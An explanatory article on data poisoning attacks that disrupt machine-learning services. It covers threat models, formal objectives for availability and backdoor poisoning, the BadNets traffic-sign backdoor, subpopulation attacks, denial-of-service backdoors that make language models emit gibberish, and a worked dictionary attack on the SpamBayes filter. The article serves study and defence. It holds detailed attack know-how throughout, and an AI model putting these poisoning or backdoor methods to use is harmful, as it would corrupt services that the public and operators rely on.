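# How poisoned training data disrupts AI services

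## What is data poisoning, and when does it count as disrupting a service?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker places harmful examples among the data, the developer trains the model on them, and the finished model makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first known attack of this kind to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Research now also covers deep neural networks, models that learn continuously and large language models, according to the review of earlier work in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

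Some attackers want one particular wrong answer, such as a "harmless" label for a single malicious file. Others want to disrupt the service for the people who depend on it, which researchers call availability poisoning. Many papers use "indiscriminate" or "untargeted" poisoning for its broadest form, in which errors spread across many kinds of ordinary inputs.

### How a model learns, and from whom

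A spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. To build one, a developer collects messages and attaches a label to each, "spam" or "legitimate". The filter turns a message into a score by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters; in the simplest design there is one for each word. Training compares the filter's verdicts with the labels and adjusts the parameters, over and over, so that the disagreement shrinks. In symbols, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

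$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a message, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the filter's output and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as output and label diverge. The developer then measures the result on a held-out test set, examples that played no part in training, and puts the filter into service.

That sum does not record where each example came from. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ poisoned samples, meaning examples the attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. The sum gains $m$ terms, and training reduces the penalty on them just as it does on the clean ones. If those terms pair ordinary messages with the label "spam", the best-fitting parameters shift towards values that classify ordinary messages as spam. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, $m/(n+m)$. For example, adding 1,000 poisoned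 messages to 99,000 clean ones gives a poisoning rate of 1%.

A large language model learns by the same kind of adjustment, except that the labels come from the text itself. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The correct answer is the token that actually follows. Pre-training takes far more text than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, and developers commonly scrape text on this scale from many public sources. Fine-tuning then continues training the pre-trained model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection, such as sample answers written by people. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which human comparisons between answers determine which outputs earn a reward.

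The same number of poisoned documents can be a large or tiny share of the training data, depending on the size of the dataset. Five hundred poisoned documents are 1% of a fine-tuning set of 50,000 documents, but 0.00005% of a pre-training corpus of a billion. The poisoning rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, because documents differ in length. Suppose an attacker supplies 100 of 10,000 documents, and each is 200 tokens long while the others average 2,000. The poisoning rate is then 1% of documents but about 0.1% of tokens.

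Operators retrain their models because a trained model doesn't update itself as spam, prices and slang change. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes continuous or periodic fine-tuning on data from live operation in the general architecture it assumes for an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch industrial control systems for cyberattacks, which often need retraining on fresh plant data because the monitored signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator collects that data can train the detector to miss real attacks later.

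When a service retrains on user feedback, strangers can influence its behaviour. A click on "report spam" can become a labelled example in the next training round, and a person who runs a thousand accounts can supply a thousand such examples without breaking into anything. Errors may also compound. If a filter hides legitimate messages and the operator's next training set counts every hidden message as confirmed spam, the second model is trained on the first one's mistakes. To limit such loops, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that go on learning in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

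### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

An outsider who sends email to a spam filter can add examples to its future training data but cannot edit anyone else's. An intruder with access to the database can add, edit and delete examples. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) lists adding, modifying and removing points as separate powers that researchers grant to hypothetical attackers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) divides attacks differently, into two threat models. In the first, the attacker may shift an example's features (the measured properties that the model receives as input) by at most $\epsilon$ and its label by at most $\nu$. In the second, the attacker may replace up to a fixed number of examples with anything. A defence proven to withstand small shifts is not guaranteed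 to withstand such replacements.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples the wrong label, which is the case $\epsilon=0$ in the notation above. For example, *Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset. In clean-label poisoning, $\nu=0$, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This matches how some services gather data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or some other outside process then decide whether it counts as malware. Clean-label attacks are also harder to catch by eye than flipped labels because, as *SAGE* (2026) observes,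 each poisoned example remains consistent with its label.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. *Exact Certification* also assumes that the attacker knows the parameter values at every step of training. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but researchers study this worst case because a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the developer built the model, though they may be able to send it inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data similar to the training set. Grey-box attackers usually train a substitute model, design poison against it and rely on the poison also damaging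 the real model.

How well an experiment predicts real attacks depends on these assumptions. A white-box experiment that ruins a classifier with a handful of examples demonstrates a weakness in the learning method, but it is a poor guide to what a stranger with a few email accounts could do. The need to avoid detection also limits the attacker. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict numbers, notes that to go undetected, poisoned points must satisfy constraints that reflect the attacker's guess about the defence.

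The same paper distinguishes attackers who do not care which errors result from those who want a certain type of error, such as predictions that are always too high. This distinction is independent of the number of victims. An attacker who wants a filter to block legitimate mail is choosing a specific error but may still inflict it on every customer.

### The two senses of "model poisoning"

Writers often use "model poisoning" for any attack that corrupts a model, including one through its data. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* entry uses this broad sense, covering both training on poisoned data and direct changes to a model's weights (parameters). But MITRE lists the entry under *Manipulate AI Model*, whose definition refers to direct manipulation, so the boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning is unclear even within one catalogue.

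The technical literature mostly uses "model poisoning" more narrowly, for tampering with a model's parameters or with the updates that change them. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send parameter updates to a central server that merges them, so a compromised participant can send a malicious update. Model poisoning can also happen through the supply chain, when a developer downloads a pre-trained model that someone has altered. Kiribuchi and colleagues also count tampering with the training program as model poisoning. The AI Act also distinguishes the terms, using "data poisoning" for manipulation of the training set and "model poisoning" for manipulation of pre-trained components.

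The narrow sense of data poisoning is useful because tampering with training data and tampering directly with a model's parameters require different remedies. Cleaning the training set does not help if an attacker has changed the parameters directly, and checking a model file for alterations gives no protection against a model that was trained on bad data.

### When the servers are up and the service is useless

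Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's ability to obtain "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Data poisoning falls under this definition because of the word "reliable". A poisoned filter may answer every request quickly and pass automatic checks that the server is responding, while its verdicts are too inaccurate to be useful. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) likewise groups eroding confidence in an AI system with interrupting or destroying it.

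The simplest form of disruption is a broad loss of accuracy, in which the model gets ordinary inputs wrong so often that people stop relying on it. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, which covers degradation through hostile inputs generally, describes an organisation that spends time and money on repairs while its employees do by hand the work the model was supposed to automate.

A narrower fault, such as a rise in false positives, is enough to disrupt a filter or a detector. A false positive is a legitimate input that the system classifies as harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs misclassified this way. A filter that handles 1,000,000 legitimate messages a day wrongly blocks 1,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 50,000 at 5%. (Both rates are illustrative, not the results of an attack.) This change lowers accuracy on legitimate mail from 99.9%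 to 95%, but a customer who receives 100 legitimate messages a day goes from losing about one every ten days to losing about five a day, without knowing which five. The operator would also struggle to correct the errors by hand. If an employee needs 30 seconds to review a wrongly blocked message, 1,000 messages take a little over eight hours, or roughly one person's working day. Reviewing 50,000 takes about 417 hours, or 52 people working full shifts, not counting the time needed to find those messages among the real spam.

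A system that generates text or images can fail by producing unusable output, such as gibberish. Some attackers use a backdoor, so that this happens only when an input contains a chosen trigger. A system can also produce good output but need several times the usual computation for each answer, which makes it slow for users and expensive for its owner. Kiribuchi and colleagues attribute wasted computation to tampering with the model and to specially crafted inputs, but do not list it among the effects of poisoned data, so the claim that poisoned data alone can cause it needs separate evidence.

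Finally, the operator may switch the service off, as Microsoft did in 2016 with its chatbot Tay, less than 24 hours after users began to interact with it. Customers then experience a complete outage, although the attacker has disabled no machine. The operator has judged that a corrupted service is worse than none. That judgement might well be right for a mail filter that blocks 50,000 legitimate messages a day, even though switching it off lets the spam in.

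Data poisoning differs from the more familiar way to disrupt an online service, which is to flood it. Flooding uses up the service's capacity, and the attacker has to keep sending requests. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* describes attackers who send masses of requests, or inputs that demand heavy and pointless computation, knowing that AI systems often run on scarce and expensive hardware. According to MITRE's *Excessive Queries*, even simple requests in sufficient volume can exploit automatic scaling and pay-per-use billing to run up the victim's costs while legitimate users wait in a queue.

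Poisoning changes a model's parameters during training, so its effects last after the attacker has gone. An operator can handle a flood of malicious requests by adding servers or blocking the senders. With a poisoned model, extra servers would only run more copies of the same faulty model, and there may be no hostile traffic to block, because the requests that go wrong come from ordinary customers.

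## How does poisoning that disrupts a service differ from planting a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rare phrase in a message. Without the trigger, the model works much as it would have without the attack. Availability poisoning instead causes errors on ordinary inputs. An attacker can do either just by adding examples to the training data.

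The standard example of a backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, added copies with a small yellow square on the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this data averaged 89.3% accuracy on unaltered signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

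### Two meanings of "availability"

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems by influence, security violation and specificity. Under influence, causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks exploit weaknesses in the finished model, so all data poisoning is causative. Under security violation, integrity attacks cause false negatives, in which the classifier labels harmful inputs as harmless. Availability attacks deny service to legitimate users, usually through false positives. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

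These axes are independent, so an availability attack can be very narrow. Barreno and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who trains a spam filter to block one particular message and a dishonest merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block shoppers on their way to a competitor's website.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides data poisoning into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. These categories were inspired by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues' *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on inputs that contain a trigger. The taxonomy counts both as integrity violations. It therefore uses "availability" to describe how widely the errors spread,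 whereas Barreno and colleagues use it to describe whom the errors hurt.

The two schemes can classify the same attack differently. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoned industrial-control detector, which learns to overlook real attacks, under availability poisoning. Under Barreno and colleagues' definitions, it is an integrity attack, because the errors are false negatives and the detector blocks no legitimate activity. Barreno and colleagues call the poisoning of the spam filter that learns to block one message an availability attack. Under the NIST definitions, it is targeted poisoning, and so an integrity violation, because it changes the answer on a single chosen input.

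Cinà and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by classifying the type of violation separately from the range of affected inputs. Both senses of "availability" are useful. The older one identifies attacks that deny people a service, and the newer one better indicates whether an ordinary accuracy test would catch an attack. But an attack that is said to "violate integrity" may still deny legitimate users their service.

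### The two objectives

The attackers' goals can be written as optimisation problems. Let $D$ be the clean training set and $D_p$ a set of at most $m$ poisoned samples. The developer trains on both and obtains the parameters

$$\theta^*(D_p)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

As before, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. The availability attacker chooses the poisoned samples to make the resulting model as bad as possible on ordinary data:

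$$\max_{|D_p|\le m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D_p)}(x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs with their correct labels, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $|D_p|$ is the number of poisoned samples. The backdoor attacker solves

$$\min_{|D_p|\le m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D_p)}(x\oplus T),\,y_t\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D_p)}(x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

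$T$ is the trigger, $x\oplus T$ is the input with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants. The first term is small when triggered inputs produce $y_t$, and the second is small when the model handles ordinary inputs correctly. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the second term.

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) expresses both kinds of attack in a common notation, but its backdoor objective contains only the first term. The second term reflects a requirement in the scenario studied by Gu and colleagues, where the victim outsources training and rejects any model that scores below a set accuracy on a private validation set. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes the same requirement as a limit on "collateral damage", meaning harm to inputs the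 attacker did not mean to affect.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker minimises the penalty for giving one chosen input $x_t$ a chosen wrong label, while leaving all other predictions unchanged.

All these problems have two levels, because the attacker picks the poison and the developer's training run then determines the parameters. Xu and colleagues note that this makes the targeted problem hard to solve directly, since the poison affects the attacker's objective only through the parameters that training produces. To see exactly what a different batch of poison would do, the attacker would have to retrain the model. Existing attacks therefore use approximations, such as assuming that most of the network stays fixed. Simpler attacks don't optimise the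 poison. Gu and colleagues, for example, stamped a pattern on randomly chosen images and changed the labels.

### What the objectives imply in practice

Suppose a service handles 1,000 inputs, 10 of which contain a trigger. A clean model with 96% accuracy makes 40 errors. A backdoor that succeeds on 99% of triggered inputs causes an average of 9.9 errors on those 10, and the other 990 inputs produce 39.6 errors at the usual 4% rate, for a total of about 50. An availability attack that cuts accuracy to 76% results in 240 errors.

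Now suppose the operator tests each model on 1,000 held-out examples without triggers. The backdoored model still scores about 96%, while the other model scores 76%. Even if the test happened to include the ten triggered inputs, the backdoored model would still score about 95%. Chance typically moves a score on 1,000 examples by about 0.6 percentage points, so the operator could easily dismiss a one-point fall, but not a 20-point fall.

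The attacks differ in visibility because a held-out test estimates the model's performance on ordinary data. An availability attacker tries to make that performance as poor as possible, while a backdoor attacker tries to preserve it. When Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a handwritten-digit recogniser, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, although they would prefer developers to stop it during training. Detecting it with these metrics assumes that the test examples are clean. An operator who takes both training and test labels from the same stream of user reports could end up measuring the model against labels the attacker supplied.

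The attacks also differ in whether the attacker needs access to inputs after training. A backdoor does nothing until someone puts the trigger into an input, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An availability attacker doesn't need this access because the model fails on ordinary customers' inputs.

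As a result, the two attacks harm different people. Availability poisoning harms members of the public who use the service, in proportion to how much they use it. A backdoor harms whoever depends on the triggered decision, such as the passengers of a car that approaches a stop sign with a sticker on it. The total number of errors is therefore a poor measure of a backdoor's severity. One misread stop sign could matter more than 200 misfiled emails, although the emails are the clearer case of a disrupted service.

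Defenders also have to look for different evidence. An example that lowers accuracy when added to the training set is suspicious, and Vassilev and colleagues describe an early defence that removes such examples one by one. This test is likely to miss a well-made backdoor, because its examples barely affect accuracy on clean data. To find backdoors, defenders instead search the model for traces of the trigger, for instance by grouping training examples by the internal activity they produce, or by reconstructing a pattern that reliably causes misclassification.

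Such traces can be quite distinct. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, which detects visual features, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. These neurons help explain why a backdoor can survive further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored US network to classify Swedish signs, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged, the new network scored 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. They achieved a larger drop by multiplying the weights of those neurons by hand, but that is model poisoning in the narrow sense, which an attacker who controls only training data could not do.

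### The same amount of poison, used two ways

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, by Khan and Abusaqer, compares the two kinds of poisoning directly. They used two standard sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Each set has ten classes, and they took 8,000 images from each for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained three kinds of classifier on these images, namely logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. The first two score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and the random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

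They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples. In the label-flipping attack, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In the backdoor attack, they put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. The attack success rate is the share of test images from the other nine classes that the model assigned to class 0 once they carried the square. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 20% of examples:

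| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | After label flipping | After backdoor, no trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
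| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor already succeeded on 96.67% to 100% of triggered images, so more poison could add little. No model lost more than 0.7 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Label flipping at the same rate lowered accuracy by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Even at 20%, the largest loss from label flipping was 7.05 points, which would annoy users but would not by itself make most services useless.

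The gap probably arises because the other training data contradicts the flipped labels more than it contradicts the backdoor. At 5%, the attacker alters 400 of the 8,000 training images. In the backdoor attack, all 400 images with the added square have the label 0, so the rule "white square means class 0" fits them perfectly. In the label-flipping attack, the 400 wrong labels are spread over ten classes of about 800 images each. Each class still has about 760 correctly labeled images, and the labels on the other 40 are split among the nine other classes. A model that learns the majority pattern will be mostly unaffected by these wrong labels.

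Random flipping is thus a weak form of availability poisoning, so the experiment shows less about what a skilled attacker could do. Khan and Abusaqer's experiment is also small and uses one fixed random seed, so some of the differences are probably noise. The random forest on Fashion-MNIST lost 0.70 points at a 5% poisoning rate but 0.20 at 20%, and the sampling error on 2,000 test images is about 0.8 points. The backdoor result is much too large to be noise, but it comes from simple models and a conspicuous trigger.

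The 2026 results also cast doubt on an older estimate of how much training data an attacker must poison. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that both availability and backdoor attackers need a relatively large share, such as 10% or 20%, but 5% was ample for a crude backdoor in these models. That was the lowest rate tested, so the experiment doesn't show at what rate the backdoor stops working.

A backdoor attacker also has a reason to use less poison. Gu and colleagues found that adding more backdoored digits made the trigger more reliable but raised the error rate on clean ones. The SVM on Fashion-MNIST likewise lost 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy at a 20% backdoor rate. An availability attacker doesn't face this trade-off, because the aim is to reduce accuracy, though the developer may spot a larger batch of bad data more easily.

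Targeted poisoning can work with even less poisoned data, but its success varies with the target. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They changed 1% of the training images too slightly for people to notice and kept the correct labels. The average success rate was 78.94%. Nearly 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials, while about 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The low poisoning rate is less alarming because these were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal details.

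### When the service fails for one group

An attacker may want to disrupt a service for some people and leave it working for everyone else. Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning for this purpose, as a middle ground between targeted and availability attacks. A subpopulation is a set of inputs that are similar by some measure. The attacker finds one either by matching known features, such as age or occupation in personal records, or by training a similar model and grouping the inputs that it represents similarly. The attacker then adds examples from that group to the training data, with wrong labels in the simplest version.

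The attack needs no trigger, and it affects members of the group whom the attacker has never seen. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on the same attack, distinguishes it from targeted poisoning because it aims at a whole distribution of inputs rather than a known list. Jagielski and colleagues assume the attacker can only add examples and doesn't know the exact training data, but has similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

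In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, 126 poisoned samples caused a 74% error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed close to that of a clean model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even if the victim trained on only half of them, only about 0.5% of the examples were poisoned. That is far below the rates in the label-flipping experiment, because the attacker has to outweigh only the correct examples from one group. Vassilev and colleagues note that the number of poisoned samples needed is proportional to the size of the subpopulation.

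An overall accuracy score can hide the damage. The service in the earlier example receives 1,000 inputs and is 96% accurate. If an attack causes a 74% error rate in a group that sends 10 of those inputs, the group gets 7.4 errors and everyone else gets 39.6. The total of 47 is slightly lower than with the backdoor. If the group sends 100 inputs, the total is 110 errors and overall accuracy falls to 89%. As the group grows, the attack becomes more disruptive and easier to see.

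Unlike a backdoor, the fault appears on ordinary inputs, so testing each group separately could reveal it. But the operator would have to choose the right group and test enough of its members. This may be difficult if the attacker found the group by clustering and it doesn't match any category in the operator's records.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested several defences and found that they had limited effect, partly because the poisoned samples look like ordinary training data. They proved that, under certain assumptions, models that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable. One such model is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. An attacker who places enough wrongly labelled examples around one group can change how that group is labelled, however many correct examples there are elsewhere in the dataset.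 The proof does not cover every learning method, but the idea behind it helps to explain why a large and mostly clean dataset may offer little protection to a small group.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning, but these attacks can cause an outage for the people affected. A spam filter that blocks nearly all legitimate mail in one minority language has stopped working for everyone who writes in that language, even if its average accuracy is high.

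### Backdoors that disrupt

A denial-of-service backdoor makes the model produce useless or endless output when the trigger appears. It combines the two objectives, since the attacker wants high loss on triggered inputs and low loss on all others. In the backdoor formula, this means replacing the term that rewards a chosen output $y_t$ with one that rewards any departure from the correct answer:

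$$\min_{|D_p|\le m}\ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D_p)}(x\oplus T),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(D_p)}(x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Gu and colleagues tested an early attack similar to this one. They gave random wrong labels to traffic signs bearing the yellow square, aiming to reduce accuracy whenever the square appeared. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square, compared with 82.0% for a clean network. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. That loss, which Gu and colleagues call marginal, is larger than the effect of some of the label-flipping attacks above, and a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice it. Later researchers have built backdoors that make language models produce gibberish or generate text without stopping.

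The NIST taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under integrity violations and not under availability, so it has no obvious place for a backdoor meant to deny service. Barreno and colleagues' definition fits such a backdoor more easily, because it depends on whether legitimate users lose the service.

The disruption such a backdoor causes depends on how often the trigger appears. In the example of 1,000 inputs, ten triggered ones add only about ten errors. To match the 240 errors of the availability attack, a backdoor that fails 99% of triggered inputs would need the trigger in about 210 of them. An attacker could send that many, but would then be the one receiving the useless answers. The backdoor spoils other people's results only if their inputs contain the trigger, either because the attacker has planted it in material they submit or because they already use it, as with a common word. A very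 common trigger would also appear in the operator's tests, which removes much of a backdoor's advantage.

Endless output is different, because one person's request can use up computing capacity that others need. An attacker could therefore disrupt the service by sending the triggered requests themselves. Like a flood of ordinary requests, the attack would last only as long as the requests did, but each request could use far more computation than a normal one.

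## How can bad training data make a filter block legitimate traffic?

An attacker can make a spam filter block ordinary mail by sending spam full of ordinary words. When the operator trains the filter on this spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The attacker does not need to plant a trigger or falsify a label.

Spammers first padded their messages with innocent words hoping to get past Bayesian filters, which spread in the early 2000s and use the words in a message to estimate how likely it is to be spam. This didn't always work. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming reported that adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. But padded spam also ended up in training sets. That same year Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. The padding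 made the filter more likely to classify any message as spam, and the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned this side effect into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Ordinary spammers would have a motive for such an attack, because a user who keeps losing real mail may switch the filter off and then see the advertisements.

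### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and "unsure". It splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many training messages of each kind contain each token. The raw spam score of a token $w$ is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain $w$. The score depends only on two shares, the share of spam that contains the token and the share of ham that does. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If the token appears only in spam, the score is 1.

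A score based on one or two messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes smooths it by mixing in a prior guess $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w).$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the token, and $s$ sets how much evidence it takes to move the score away from $x$.

To judge a new message $E$, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests:

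$$I(E)=\frac{1+H(E)-S(E)}{2},\qquad H(E)=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens used. The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ gives the probability that a chi-square variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. $S(E)$ has the same formula as $H(E)$, but with each $f(w)$ replaced by $1-f(w)$. If most tokens have high scores, $H$ is close to 1 and $S$ is close to 0, so the message score $I$ is close to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

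### Why correctly labelled spam is enough

Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, for instance every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the organisation always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. This is clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. The attack exploits the scoring, which counts every word in a spam message as evidence of spam, including words the attacker added only to influence the filter.

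Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and some word appears in 20 of the ham messages and 1 of the spam messages. Its raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05, which makes it a strong sign of legitimate mail. The attacker now sends 101 messages that all contain the word. The training set then has 5,101 spam messages, 102 of them with the word, and the score becomes

$$\frac{102/5{,}101}{102/5{,}101+20/5{,}000}\approx 0.83.$$

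A more common word, found in 500 ham and 25 spam messages, also starts at about 0.05. After the attack, 126 spam messages contain it, and its score is

$$\frac{126/5{,}101}{126/5{,}101+500/5{,}000}\approx 0.20.$$

The rarer word's score moves further because the attack adds the same 101 messages, about 2% of all spam, to both words' spam counts. That 2% is small next to the 10% of ham that contains the common word, but well above the 0.4% that contains the rare one. A word's score passes 0.5 when its share of spam exceeds its share of ham, so the attack turns any word found in fewer than about 100 of the 5,000 ham messages into a sign of spam. That probably includes most of the words that mark a message as someone's real correspondence, such as the names of clients and projects.

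Smoothing gives little protection because the attacker supplies many training messages. With $x=0.5$ and $s=1$ (values chosen for illustration), a word that is not in the training data scores 0.5, and SpamBayes ignores it. After 101 attack messages containing it, the word scores 0.995.

The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its word scores the attack raises. A message with ten deciding words that all score 0.05 has a message score of almost 0. If the attack raises four of those words to 0.83, the message score is about 0.11, and SpamBayes still delivers the message as ham. If it raises five, the score is about 0.24, and SpamBayes marks the message as unsure. If it raises nine, the score is about 0.97, and SpamBayes sends the message to the spam folder.

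### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues reason that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should put every possible word into each attack message, because adding a word raises that word's spam score, hardly affects the scores of other words, and never lowers a message's spam score. Nobody can send every possible word, but the researchers simulated this "optimal" attack and compared it with attacks using two practical word lists: the 98,568 words of the GNU Aspell English dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. About 61,000 words are on both lists.

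The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 39,399 legitimate messages (ham) and 52,790 spam messages, based on email from the energy company Enron. The main experiment used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and measured errors on messages kept out of training. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The optimal attack quickly pushed that rate towards 100%. The Aspell list did the least damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in real email.

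Barreno and colleagues give a fuller breakdown from a later experiment with smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% of the messages (about ten) poisoned.

| Word list in the attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
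| Every token (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

Anyone who monitors a filter by how much spam it catches could miss this attack. The last column shows that the attack improves the catch rate, because a model that rates nearly every word as suspicious also catches nearly all the spam.

Nelson and colleagues call the filter unusable when 1% of its training data is poisoned, and Barreno and colleagues call a false-positive rate of 10% unusable. Neither experiment tested this on users, but the judgement seems fair. The unsure label doesn't solve the problem either. If the mail program puts unsure messages in a separate folder, people have to search it for real mail, and if it leaves them in the inbox, people have to read through spam there.

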